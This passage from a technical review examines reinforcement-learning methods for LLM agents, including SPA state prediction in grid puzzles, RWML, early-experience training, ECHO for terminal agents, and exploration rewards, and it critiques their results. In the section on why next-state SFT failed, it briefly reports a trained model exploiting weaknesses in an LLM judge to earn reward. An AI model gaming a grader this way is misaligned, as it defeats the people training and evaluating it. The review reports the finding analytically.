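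Their formula explains less about the puzzle games, where k was only 8. A puzzle with p = 1/8 has a pass@8 of 66 per cent, so training on it can still raise that figure considerably. The Sokoban score fell from 47.3 to 34.0 even though ordinary reward training could have raised it at 8 attempts.

Other papers have found both patterns or argued for a trade-off. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports two phases in training a model at the scale of a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rises and then levels off, while pass@1 keeps climbing. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), reward training without outside exploration mostly reweights the attempts a model already samples, whereas search or a stronger teacher can change which attempts are available. An exploration stage might also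 change which attempts are available if it makes the model try things it otherwise would not.

Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction with an environment over several turns might help reward training overcome this limit. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a search tool. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is pass@k with each attempt limited to T rounds of interaction. T matters for a question such as the nationality of a film's director, because the agent has to find the director's name before it can look up the nationality, and repeating the first search won't answer the question.

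On 100 questions of that kind, the untrained agent solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts, the reward-trained agent solved 81, and an agent trained with SFT on expert demonstrations of the same training questions solved 73. SFT cut the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15, while reward training raised it to 45.

The four-question gain is weak evidence. Reward training gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five if each of the six were equally likely to go either way. On mathematics problems without a tool, where the training should have made no difference, it gained three problems and lost three. The evidence for an advantage over SFT is stronger, since the reward-trained agent solved nine questions that the SFT agent missed and missed only one that the SFT agent solved. Zhai and colleagues attribute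 the gain to reweighting strategies the model already had, so their agent may have learned to use rare strategies often enough for them to appear in 64 attempts.

The puzzle games also involve several turns, and pass@8 fell there in most cases, so interaction alone does not prevent the collapse. Chen, Zhu and colleagues nevertheless take the optimistic view. In their Sokoban run, pass@k rose for the first 400 steps of reward training, even at k = 1,024, and then declined. If that run began after their SFT stage, as the surrounding discussion suggests, part of the early rise was recovery from the drop in pass@8 that SFT itself causes.

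### How SPA trains an agent

SPA begins by making the boards easier to read. A sentence after each board gives the row and column of every important object, counting from 0. These descriptions lowered perplexity on Sokoban from 164 to 20, although some of that drop may come from the sentences themselves, which follow a fixed pattern and are easy to predict. The training then has four steps:

1. The untrained model plays the game. On each turn it writes a description of the current state, its plan, a prediction of the state after its moves, and the moves.
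2. A program replaces the model's description and prediction with the true states from the simulator. The moves stay as the model chose them.
3. SFT trains the model to reproduce these corrected traces, with 1,280 samples and usually five passes, or epochs, through them.
4. PPO trains the resulting model on the task reward for 1,000 steps.

An example from the researchers' Sokoban prompt shows what a trace contains. These are rows 2 to 4 of the board before and after the agent's moves, with P for the player, X for the box, O for the target and # for a wall:

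```
Before      After
#_P###      #__###
#_X#_#      #__#_#
#__O_#      #PXO_#
```

The agent's moves are down, left and down:

| Move | Player | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2,2) | (3,2) |
| Down | (3,2) | (4,2) |
| Left | (3,1) | (4,2) |
| Down | (4,1) | (4,2) |

The box is now directly left of the target at (4,3), and the player is behind it, so one push to the right will solve the puzzle. The model has to predict the combined result of all three moves. If it had missed the push in the first move and written that the box was still at (3,2), the program would have corrected this to (4,2) before SFT.

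The SFT loss is the average of −log p over the tokens that count:

L = −Σ Mᵢ log p(τᵢ | τ₁ … τᵢ₋₁) / Σ Mᵢ

Here τᵢ is the i-th token of the trace. The mask Mᵢ is 1 for tokens in the model's reasoning and answer and 0 for text the environment supplied. If three tokens have a mask of 1 and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22)/3, or 0.34. The model can copy most of the current state from the board in front of it, but it needs the rules of the game to predict the next state. The loss also covers the moves, so the model imitates its own play, good or bad.

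This loss doesn't use reward, so the first three steps are an exploration stage. This stage differs from the reward-free exploration in the theorems because the prompt includes the aim of the game, and the model explores by trying to win.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, separates methods that use prediction only as a warm-up from methods in which the agent writes out its predictions when it acts. SPA combines the two by training the agent to predict before PPO begins and having it keep writing predictions during PPO. Any benefit could therefore come through the weights, the written text or both.

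### Results for four models

Each cell in the table gives pass@1 and then pass@8, in per cent. LLaMA-1B is a Meta model with about a billion parameters. The FrozenLake grid was 4-by-4 for the three smaller models and 6-by-6 for Qwen-3B.

| Game and model | Untrained | PPO alone | PPO with descriptions | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen-0.5B | 5.5 / 25.8 | 16.9 / 35.9 | 20.4 / 38.7 | 36.7 / 45.3 |
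| Sokoban, LLaMA-1B | 8.3 / 33.2 | 21.2 / 39.8 | 31.6 / 44.1 | 53.0 / 68.0 |
| Sokoban, Qwen-1.5B | 16.3 / 47.3 | 25.6 / 34.0 | 52.7 / 53.9 | 59.8 / 69.5 |
| Sokoban, Qwen-3B | 12.5 / 35.9 | 31.4 / 35.5 | 26.2 / 27.7 | 49.7 / 58.2 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen-0.5B | 8.1 / 32.8 | 22.8 / 30.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 46.9 / 65.6 |
| FrozenLake, LLaMA-1B | 10.2 / 41.0 | 10.8 / 24.6 | 19.3 / 29.7 | 64.8 / 71.1 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen-1.5B | 17.2 / 49.2 | 22.1 / 30.7 | 27.6 / 34.8 | 70.9 / 75.0 |
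| FrozenLake, Qwen-3B | 6.9 / 26.9 | 7.6 / 16.0 | 24.7 / 35.5 | 41.3 / 46.1 |
| Sudoku, Qwen-0.5B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.5 / 14.1 | 18.2 / 43.8 |
| Sudoku, LLaMA-1B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 45.0 / 71.1 | 81.3 / 100 |
| Sudoku, Qwen-1.5B | 1.6 / 11.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 72.3 | 59.6 / 94.9 |
| Sudoku, Qwen-3B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 24.1 / 26.2 | 69.9 / 89.8 |

SPA finished first in every row on both measures. Its pass@8 also ended above the untrained model's in all 12 rows, so at eight attempts the collapse did not occur. (SPA also beat VAGEN, a method that rewards correct predictions during PPO.)

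Of the headline improvement for Qwen-1.5B in Sokoban, from 25.6 to 59.8, 27.1 points came from adding the descriptions to ordinary PPO and only 7.1 from the exploration stage. In FrozenLake, by contrast, the descriptions added 5.5 points and the exploration stage added 43.3. Across the 12 rows, the exploration stage added between 7.1 and 45.8 points to pass@1. The smallest gain was for Qwen-1.5B in Sokoban, the combination the researchers used for most of their further tests.

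They also ran the exploration stage without the descriptions for that model and game. The results fill in the fourth cell of a two-by-two comparison:

| Sokoban, Qwen-1.5B | PPO only | Exploration stage, then PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Board alone | 25.6 / 34.0 | 36.3 / 40.6 |
| Board with descriptions | 52.7 / 53.9 | 59.8 / 69.5 |

The exploration stage helped with or without the descriptions. With the board alone, however, pass@8 still ended below the untrained model's 47.3, so here the stage overcame the collapse only when the descriptions were included.

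Repeating the experiment with GRPO gave similar results. The exploration stage raised pass@1 only from 40.5 to 42.2 per cent in Sokoban, but from 31.3 to 74.1 per cent in FrozenLake.

### Worse before it gets better

Most of the models played worse right after SFT. Pass@8 fell for all four models in both Sokoban and FrozenLake. In Sokoban, Qwen-1.5B's pass@1 fell from 15.7 per cent with descriptions to 8.3, and its pass@8 from 43.8 to 36.7. Anyone testing the models at this point would have concluded that the exploration stage had failed.

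This helps separate the reasons why exploring first might help. In Sokoban and FrozenLake, the SFT models began PPO with fewer successes to learn from and worse coverage, at least as measured by pass@8, but still learned more. Easier discovery of the reward therefore cannot explain their later lead. Since only the weights carried over, this is good evidence for the starting-point claim.

In Sudoku, by contrast, the SFT raised Qwen-1.5B's pass@8 from 2.3 to 24.2 per cent and LLaMA-1B's from 0.8 to 9.8 per cent. PPO then had many more successes to reinforce, so discovery could account for part of the gain.

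The goal of each game stayed the same, so these trials don't test whether the models could reuse their knowledge for a new reward. The extra experience from the exploration stage is unlikely to explain the gains, because that stage used only 1,280 samples, while the 1,000 PPO updates that followed, with eight attempts at each puzzle, used at least 8,000 attempts. A strict comparison would still have given the PPO-only agents the extra samples.

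### Which part of the experience matters

SFT could help just by giving the model practice with the required format or more familiarity with the game's symbols. To test this, the researchers varied the early stage for Qwen-1.5B in Sokoban. In every row below, PPO used boards with descriptions.

| Early stage before PPO | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| SPA, one epoch | 29.2 | 52.7 |
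| SPA, five epochs | 59.8 | 69.5 |
| SPA with the model's own states left uncorrected | 39.2 | 44.2 |
| Random moves and a fixed sentence, one epoch | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Random moves and a fixed sentence, five epochs | 20.2 | 50.0 |

Leaving the model's own states uncorrected changes only whether the states are true, while the format, the moves and the amount of text stay the same. Training this way scored 20 points lower than full SPA and 13 points lower than skipping the early stage. Practice with the format therefore cannot explain SPA's gain.

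In another test, the researchers replaced the state descriptions and predictions in the SFT data with a placeholder and excluded it from the loss, so the model learned only from the remaining text, including its moves. PPO then did no better than it did without SFT. This suggests that the descriptions and predictions were the useful part of the data. However, training on traces with a placeholder in the middle is unusual and may itself have affected the result, so the uncorrected version is a cleaner control.

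True descriptions also matter during reward training. When the researchers replaced the coordinates in the sentences with random ones at every step, PPO made almost no progress. Some of this failure could come from the false coordinates misleading the model, since a model that relies on them will look for the box in the wrong place.

The amount of SFT made a large difference. One epoch left the model 23.5 points behind a model with no early stage, while five epochs put it 7.1 points ahead. Pass@8 after one epoch was about the same as with no early stage, so the model had mainly become less reliable. Its replies were also much shorter after one epoch, at about 65 tokens compared with 160 to 175 after later epochs, possibly because it had not yet learned to write out both states in full. The researchers stopped at five epochs, so the study does not show whether a sixth would have helped or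 harmed.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues take the random-move result to mean that exploration needs a policy with some prior knowledge of the game. That is plausible in Sokoban, where a random player seldom lines up a push and can easily get the box stuck. But the random version also replaced the model's reasoning with one sentence, "I will push the box to the target", whatever the move was. The model may have done badly because it learned from poor moves, or because it learned to write a sentence unrelated to the move that followed. Randomising only the moves, while keeping the reasoning varied and accurate, would have distinguished these explanations.

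Malformed replies were also a problem for LLaMA-1B. When the researchers removed traces that lacked a state description, a prediction or an answer, later reward training became more stable and reached higher scores.

The researchers separately tested whether the plan and the prediction each add something to the other. Without coordinates, traces with both led to a pass@1 of 36.3 per cent, compared with 28.9 for traces with only the prediction, so the plan does add something. To test the prediction's contribution, the researchers compared the full version with ordinary PPO, which scored 25.6. That agent wrote plans without predictions, but it had also skipped the SFT stage, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the prediction as they intended.

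The agent's predictions were often wrong. Just after SFT, 31.9 per cent of them matched the true next state. Accuracy rose to 44.4 per cent in the first 100 steps of PPO, even though PPO rewarded only success at the puzzle. It then levelled off at about 47 per cent, while the success rate kept rising for much longer. Because more than half of its predictions were still wrong, the agent cannot have been using them as a dependable simulator. The researchers instead describe SPA as a good initialisation for reward training.

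### Fewer states, more of them useful

The early stage does not appear to have made the agents explore more widely, since agents that went through it visited fewer different states after training. Weaker agents trained by PPO alone visited 40 different states in Sokoban and 32 in FrozenLake, while stronger SPA agents visited 25 and 23. However, a larger share of the SPA agents' states lay on at least one successful path: 48 per cent compared with 12.5 per cent in Sokoban, and 78.3 per cent compared with 28.1 per cent in FrozenLake. By these figures, the SPA agents visited about 12 useful states in Sokoban, compared with five for PPO alone, and about 18 in FrozenLake, compared with nine.

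The sequences of moves also became more varied. Chen, Zhu and colleagues conclude that SPA produces more useful exploration, but not more exploration overall. However, a state counts as useful only if the agent went on to win from there, so the share of useful states tends to rise whenever an agent wins more often, whatever the cause. The measure describes the better agents well but does not show that their way of exploring made them better. It does rule out the idea that SPA works simply by making the trained agent visit more states. A rise in pass@8 need not mean wider coverage either, since it can come from attempts that differ from one another at points that affect the outcome.

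### Larger boards and other games

The study tested three kinds of transfer. In the first, Qwen-3B learned to predict states on a 4-by-4 FrozenLake board and then received reward training on 6-by-6 boards. It learned faster and performed better at the end than agents without the early stage, though its final performance was below that of an agent whose early stage was also on the larger boards. The rules of movement are the same at both sizes, so this result is consistent with the case for exploring first. A designer could have an agent explore in an easy environment before reward training in a harder one.

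In the second test, an agent that had completed SPA on 6-by-6 Sokoban boards with one box tried 10-by-10 boards with two boxes, without further training. It solved 0.9 per cent in one attempt and 3.1 per cent in several, compared with 0.1 and 0.8 per cent for an agent trained directly on the large boards. Most of the study's percentages fit a test set of 256 puzzles. If that was its size, the SPA agent solved about eight puzzles when given several attempts, and the other agent solved two. The difference favours SPA, but the SPA agent hardly generalised, since it failed about 99 per cent of single attempts, and the comparison agent had learned next to nothing.

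Finally, an agent trained on Sokoban did no better at FrozenLake than the untrained model. It scored 15.9 per cent on pass@1, slightly below the untrained model's 17.2, and both scored 49.2 per cent with more attempts. The researchers did not then train this agent on FrozenLake's reward, so the test does not show whether experience in one game could speed up reward training in another.

### True states, small models and single runs

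The strongest practical objection to SPA is that it relies on the simulator for true states, and the uncorrected version shows how much SPA depends on them. This requirement is easy to meet in these games because the whole board is visible. The true next state is the next board the agent sees, and a short program can read off the coordinates. An agent on a website often cannot see the state that matters, such as whether an order has gone through, and no program can supply a correct description of it. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by training their model to predict the text the environment returned, which the agent always has.

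Most of the figures seem to come from single training runs, with no measure of how much results vary between runs. That variation could be large. GRPO on boards without descriptions ended with a success rate of zero in both Sokoban and FrozenLake, far below the untrained model. The researchers later examined 12 FrozenLake runs with accurate state information and found that two failed to beat ordinary PPO. They acknowledge that training was fragile where the game contains randomness. Chance could explain the 7.1-point gain in Sokoban and the 1.7-point gain with GRPO, but it is unlikely to explain the 43-point gap in FrozenLake, which was repeated with another algorithm and in the same direction for four models.

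The trained models had between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model with no training on these games, solved every FrozenLake puzzle within eight attempts, and its pass@1 of 68.8 per cent was close to the 70.9 per cent that Qwen-1.5B reached after SPA. A model that already plays a game well may gain little from a stage that teaches its rules. The method should therefore matter most in environments that are unfamiliar even to large models, but this study did not test it in such environments.

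The researchers tried one setting closer to ordinary language, ALFWorld, where SPA raised Qwen-0.5B's pass@1 from 30.4 to 52.1 per cent and its pass@8 from 76.5 to 93.3 per cent. The gain was large, and reward training alone had already worked well there, although similar fine-tuning has failed in other ALFWorld trials.

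## Trials with language agents in households, tools and terminals

Agents in houses and on websites see much less of their surroundings than SPA's puzzle players did. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent must open a drawer to find out what is in it. Most methods researchers have tried in such environments train the agent to predict the text the environment returns. They differ in who chooses the actions, how they score a prediction, and whether prediction training comes before reward training or runs alongside it.

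### Branching from an expert's path

Zhang and colleagues collected their transitions by trying alternatives to an expert's actions, so the data stay close to the expert's path. If an expert in the corridor walked from cell 2 to cell 4, the agent would also try moving left from cells 2 and 3. It would learn nothing about moves from cells 0 and 1, which the expert never entered.

At each of 21,031 demonstration steps in ALFWorld, the researchers also tried eight other permitted actions chosen at random, which gave 189,279 transitions in all. For a travel-planning test with only 45 demonstrations, they tried every valid action at each step and collected more than 70,000 transitions. Random moves had worked badly in SPA's Sokoban trial, but here each random action takes the agent only one step off the expert's path. The next one starts from an expert state again, so the agent cannot wander into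 a dead end.

The researchers used these data in two ways. One was next-state prediction, in which the model first learns to predict the returned text and then to imitate the expert. In a customer-service test, for example, a model called a tool by a slightly wrong name and received a message that the action was unknown. Learning to predict that message can teach the model which tools exist.

In self-reflection, the model reads the expert's action, a few alternatives and the results of each, then explains why the expert's choice was better. For a shopper with a $20 limit, it might explain that a $15 blue shirt is within budget but a $30 red one is not. The researchers then train the model to produce both the explanation and the expert's action from the state alone.

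The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, before any reward training. All are success rates in per cent except the SearchQA score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Test | What the agent does | Imitation only | Next-state prediction | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | Simulated experiments | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
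| TravelPlanner | Plans trips within a budget | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 | Uses software tools | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench | Serves customers | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | Answers questions by searching | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | Shops online | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | Operates websites | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation on all eight tests, and did so for two other models as well. Some of the gains are small in absolute terms. The WebArena-Lite percentages are consistent with a set of 165 tasks, on which the improvement would be six tasks. Next-state prediction used no more training updates than imitation, so longer training does not explain its advantage.

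Two comparisons suggest that the recorded results matter. In one, the researchers told the model which actions came from the expert and trained it to prefer them, without showing it what any action led to. The model scored 82.8 per cent in ALFWorld and 53.1 in WebShop, better than imitation but worse than either new method. Its training soon collapsed. In the other, the model explained the expert's actions without seeing any results, and training on those explanations lowered its scores to 74.2 and 25.0.

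Some of the tests have a second set of tasks that differ from the training tasks. In the most favourable case, on ALFWorld's second set, next-state prediction raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 63.3 to 78.1 per cent, a much larger gain than on familiar tasks. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 3.1 points on unfamiliar tasks and 5.5 on familiar ones. The benefit generally carried over to new tasks but was not consistently larger there.

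Zhang and colleagues then applied identical GRPO training to agents with different preparation. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B before and after it:

| Test | No preparation | Imitation only | Next-state prediction | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 14.8 → 77.6 | 78.1 → 91.4 | 82.8 → 96.9 | 82.0 → 97.7 |
| WebShop | 0.8 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 84.4 | 56.2 → 91.4 | 62.2 → 89.8 |
| SearchQA | 28.8 → 48.0 | 44.8 → 48.6 | 46.8 → 51.1 | 48.4 → 51.4 |

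The agents with early experience started and finished ahead of those trained only by imitation. This is useful evidence for exploring before optimising reward, but the agents with early experience had also learned from expert demonstrations, which took them to states they might not have found alone. Fewer demonstrations can be enough, since in WebShop an eighth of them, combined with early experience, beat imitation of the full set. The study does not show what an agent would gain from early experience without expert demonstrations.

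The advantage over imitation may also depend on how well imitation works. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reproduces these methods. With Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, imitation scored 82.5 per cent, next-state prediction 83.1 and self-reflection 83.3. In τ²-Bench, another customer-service test, a newer model scored 43.7, 43.3 and 45.0, in the same order. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The reproduction did not follow these methods with reward training, so it does not test the results after GRPO.

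### Rewarding predictions for their meaning

The same paper's own method, reinforcement world model learning (RWML), does without the expert. In ALFWorld it works as follows:

1. The untrained model attempts each training task three times, and the researchers split these attempts into transitions.
2. A copy of the model learns from a tenth of the transitions, then tries to predict each of the others ten times. The researchers discard nine in ten of the transitions it finds easy.
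3. The original model reads the recent history and an action, reasons about what will happen, and writes a prediction of the next text.
4. The model earns a reward of 1 if its prediction is close enough in meaning to the real text, and 0 otherwise. GRPO trains it on this reward.
5. GRPO then trains the resulting model on the task reward.

To measure closeness, a separate network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The reward uses the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. With a threshold of 0.8, only the first pair earns the reward.

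GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight predictions pass the threshold, those three each get +1.29 and the other five each get −0.77, so training makes the passing predictions more likely. This reward does not influence exploration, because the agent has already chosen its actions. If the agent earned it while still choosing actions, it might stay where outcomes were predictable.

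*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. Three of the researchers had also worked on the original, so the replication is not fully independent. The table gives success rates before and after training on the task reward. "Next-state SFT" means training on the same transitions to reproduce the real next text word for word.

| Early stage | ALFWorld, original | ALFWorld, replication | τ²-Bench, original | τ²-Bench, replication |
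|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 → 81.0 | 17.7 → 78.3 | 31.9 → 38.0 | 33.7 → 39.3 |
| Next-state SFT | 2.8 → 80.4 | 3.5 → 60.8 | 27.9 → 40.3 | 26.0 → 38.3 |
| RWML | 32.6 → 87.9 | 32.7 → 84.4 | 38.8 → 43.7 | 36.3 → 45.0 |

The studies average ALFWorld's familiar and unfamiliar tasks differently, so the fairest comparisons are within a column. (The published 80.4 may be slightly too high, since its two component scores give about 78 under the weighting that fits the other rows.)

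RWML improved the final result by about six points in all four comparisons. Before the agent received any task reward, RWML had already more than doubled its ALFWorld success rate. A control model rewarded only for correct formatting rose from 13.0 to 15.1 per cent, so most of RWML's early improvement came from learning to predict. The share of invalid or unhelpful actions fell from 59 to 39 per cent.

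Because the agents played better after RWML, they also had more successes to learn from. If all tasks were equally hard, the replication's success rates would give a group of eight attempts at least one success 79 per cent of the time for the untrained model, 96 per cent after RWML, and 25 per cent after SFT. RWML's final advantage could therefore be partly due to the agents finding the reward more easily. SPA's Sokoban and FrozenLake trials are clearer evidence for the starting-point claim, because the agents played worse after the early stage and still finished ahead.

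The gain also depended on the settings. Xu and colleagues varied RWML one setting at a time in ALFWorld, where reward training alone reached 78.3 per cent and standard RWML 84.4:

| Change to RWML | Final score |
|---|---|
| Looser similarity threshold, 0.5 | 71.9 |
| Stricter similarity threshold, 0.9 | 76.1 |
| Predictions for three steps at once | 75.6 |
| A language model judges the predictions | 78.7 |
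| Transitions from expert demonstrations | 74.0 |

None of these versions clearly beat skipping the early stage. A designer working with a new environment would not know the right threshold in advance, and finding it would take several full training runs. The last row is a rare direct test of whether the source of the transitions matters. The agent did 10 points better with its own experience than with an expert's, perhaps because experts seldom make the mistakes that an untrained agent has to learn about.

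Both studies report variation over three repeats, but in the replication these were repeated evaluations of the same trained model, so they do not show how much the result would change if the model were trained again. The early stage also used extra computation, about 16 GPU-hours in ALFWorld on top of 60 for reward training, and the agents without it received no additional computation to match.

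*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* also compares its final ALFWorld score of 87.9 with scores of about 83 for its reproductions of Zhang and colleagues' methods. This comparison gives RWML an advantage, because only the RWML agent was then trained on reward. Zhang and colleagues' own agents based on the same Qwen model scored 97 to 98 per cent after training with GRPO, though the test set-up was somewhat different. Expert demonstrations still appear to be useful where they are available.

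### Why next-state SFT failed in ALFWorld

SFT on next states helped in the grid puzzles and was part of Zhang and colleagues' successful recipe, but in the table above it almost destroyed the model's ability to do household tasks. After reward training, the SFT agent in the original study had caught up with the agent that skipped the early stage, while the SFT agent in the replication was still 17.5 points behind.

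The RWML paper attributes the problem to SFT's reliance on exact wording. Suppose the agent walks to a desk and the environment lists a credit card and a keychain. SFT gives no credit for the same information in other words. It also trains the model to name objects it has not yet seen, which it can only guess. In Sokoban, the rules fully determine the next position and its coordinates have only one correct form, so a prediction with the right meaning also has the right wording. SFT also helped in FrozenLake, where the next position is less predictable because the player can slip.

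Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. They found that predicting whole retrieved documents worked poorly in SearchQA, so they used summaries as targets, as they did for web pages in WebShop. But in ALFWorld, agents trained on the environment's own wording still improved.

Scoring predictions by meaning does not guarantee good results either. When a large language model judged the predictions and gave partial credit, the RWML agent's success rate before reward training was only 3.6 per cent. The judge sometimes rewarded answers that exploited its weaknesses. The success rate was 14.5 per cent when the same judge gave all-or-nothing marks, and 32.6 per cent when embeddings were used for scoring instead.

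The experiments also differ in what else the model was trained to produce. SPA's training text included the model's reasoning and moves, and Zhang and colleagues followed next-state prediction with imitation of an expert. The SFT agents in the RWML experiments were trained only to predict next states, not to reason or choose actions, before they had to act. This difference seems the most likely reason for the immediate collapse, and it fits SPA's gain in ALFWorld itself. Adding the model's own reasoning and actions to the SFT data would test this explanation.

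SFT also caused more forgetting than RWML. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77.3 to 67.2 per cent after SFT in ALFWorld and to 74.9 after RWML. The newer model used for τ²-Bench lost less than a point after SFT, and SFT harmed the agent's performance much less there. This is only weak evidence that forgetting caused the failure, because the model and the environment both changed.

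Bad data probably played a smaller part. In the original study, 43 per cent of the untrained model's actions in ALFWorld were invalid, and a model can learn little from most invalid actions except that nothing happens. Without the step that removes easy transitions, even RWML collapsed to 2.9 per cent, though not when a script supplied only valid actions. But Xu and colleagues discarded invalid actions before training, and their SFT agent still failed. Removing easy transitions may even have hurt SFT by leaving it with the ones hardest to predict, including lists of unseen objects.

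Label quality is another possible explanation. False descriptions harmed SPA, whereas ALFWorld's text is true but incomplete, because it leaves out closed drawers and other rooms. The simulator tracks the full state, so researchers could add that state to the training text and test whether SFT then helps. None of the trials here did this or varied the other factors one at a time, so the relative importance of these explanations is untested.

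### Predicting terminal output during reward training

An agent that trains on reward also collects transitions, and most training methods ignore them. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, put them to use without any earlier stage. Their agents type commands into a computer terminal, read what it prints, and receive a reward of 1 if the finished work passes a set of tests. ECHO adds a second term to the GRPO loss:

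L = L(commands) + λ · L(terminal output)

The first term is ordinary reward training. The second is the average of −log p over the tokens the terminal printed, so it trains the model to predict the results of its own commands. λ sets the weight of the second term. The method needs no extra attempts and little extra computation, because the model already reads the output before choosing its next command.

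The second term matters most when the agent fails. The smallest model often succeeded in fewer than 15 per cent of its training attempts. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, they give GRPO no training signal, but their error messages and file listings still show how the terminal works.

Each cell below gives the success rate after 500 steps of GRPO alone, then after 500 steps of GRPO with ECHO. TerminalBench-2.0 is a public set of 89 hard tasks.

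| Starting model | Tasks like those in training | Internal test of other tasks | TBLite, a set for small models | TerminalBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 / 63.7 | 16.2 / 18.9 | 9.5 / 11.4 | 2.7 / 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after expert SFT | 63.5 / 73.1 | 18.8 / 22.7 | 11.6 / 12.9 | 7.6 / 7.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 / 65.0 | 17.9 / 19.8 | 9.8 / 15.1 | 5.2 / 10.8 |

ECHO did better in every comparison, but its headline result, a doubling on TerminalBench-2.0, is based on few successes. With five attempts at each task, Qwen3-8B's successes rose from 12 to 23 out of 445 attempts, and Qwen3-14B's rose from 23 to 48. The model first trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations gained only one success.

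Prediction provided some of the benefit of expert demonstrations. On the first three tests, Qwen3-8B trained with ECHO and no demonstrations roughly matched the expert-trained model that used GRPO alone. On TerminalBench-2.0, it closed about half of the gap with that model. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the agent can learn from its own experience how terminals respond, but that demonstrations still help with strategy, such as which command to try first and when to stop.

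The agents did learn to predict what a terminal would print. On sessions recorded from a larger model, Qwen3-8B's average loss on terminal output fell from 0.29 to 0.07 for tasks like those in training, which is like raising the probability of a typical token from 75 to 93 per cent. On the internal test of other tasks, the loss fell from 0.46 to 0.32. Training on reward alone, with GRPO, greatly improved the success rate but hardly changed these losses.

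Values of the weight λ from 0.01 to 0.05 worked, and smaller ones had no reliable effect. At 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 training could collapse into sessions whose output was easy to predict but useless. The prediction loss changes the same model weights that choose the commands, although it does not directly reward commands with predictable output.

In a last experiment, the researchers removed the reward and trained their best 8-billion-parameter ECHO agent only to predict the output as it attempted tasks for up to 100 more training steps. Its success rate rose by 3.8 points on tasks like those in training. On two sets of less familiar tasks, it rose by 10.0 and 5.2 points, provided the researchers kept only sessions in which every command was valid. On TBLite, it fell by 3.9 points.

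These are the best changes observed for each set, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that in the set with the largest gain, which involves writing Python scripts, error messages point directly to what should change. In TBLite, much of what matters stays hidden in files and running processes. The agent also had 500 steps of reward training before it learned from transitions alone, which reverses the usual order. The experiment therefore shows that a competent agent can still benefit from reward-free experience, but provides little evidence about whether one without prior reward training would.

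### Training agents to explore

Predicting what a command will print does not by itself make an agent explore. Ye and colleagues, who identified premature exploitation in language agents, measured how well agents explore and then trained them to do it better. For each environment, they listed checkpoints, such as rooms an agent can reach, important objects, and things it can open or use. An agent's score is the share of checkpoints it discovers, so an agent that finds nine of the 20 checkpoints in a house scores 45 per cent.

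They gave agents up to 100 steps and no task in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a game of gathering and combining materials. Qwen3-4B found 28.5 per cent of the checkpoints on average. Ordinary GRPO training on tasks made it better at them but reduced the share of checkpoints it found to 18.8 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model from Anthropic, found 89.5 per cent.

To counter this, Ye and colleagues mixed task attempts with exploration attempts in a ratio of five to one, and used the checkpoint score as the reward for the exploration attempts. The table shows average task success across the three environments, with no exploration before the test.

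| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 23.4 |
| Exploration only | 39.0 | 48.7 |
| Tasks only | 68.4 | 73.9 |
| Tasks and exploration mixed | 70.9 | 77.2 |

Exploration training alone doubled Qwen3-4B's success rate, which suggests that exploring and completing tasks require some of the same skills. The mixed agents did best, although most of Qwen3-4B's gain over task training was on ALFWorld (84.6 to 90.5), with almost none on ScienceWorld (54.9 to 55.2). Task training and mixed training both ran for up to 300 steps, so the mixed agents probably made fewer attempts at tasks.

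In failed attempts, agents with task training alone repeated an action 63 per cent of the time and never recovered from an error. Mixed agents repeated an action 25 per cent of the time and recovered from errors 20 per cent of the time. They also coped better in versions of ALFWorld where the researchers moved objects, added distracting ones or changed what an action requires.

The checkpoint reward requires someone to know what is worth finding. In a simulated house, the designer has a full list of these things. There may be no list for an unfamiliar company's software, and writing one could take as much work as writing task rewards.

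Ye and colleagues also let agents explore at deployment. The agent first explores the environment where it will work, without knowing its task, and writes a summary. It then receives the task and keeps the summary in its prompt. The summary serves the same purpose as the corridor agent's table of transitions, and the agent's weights don't change.

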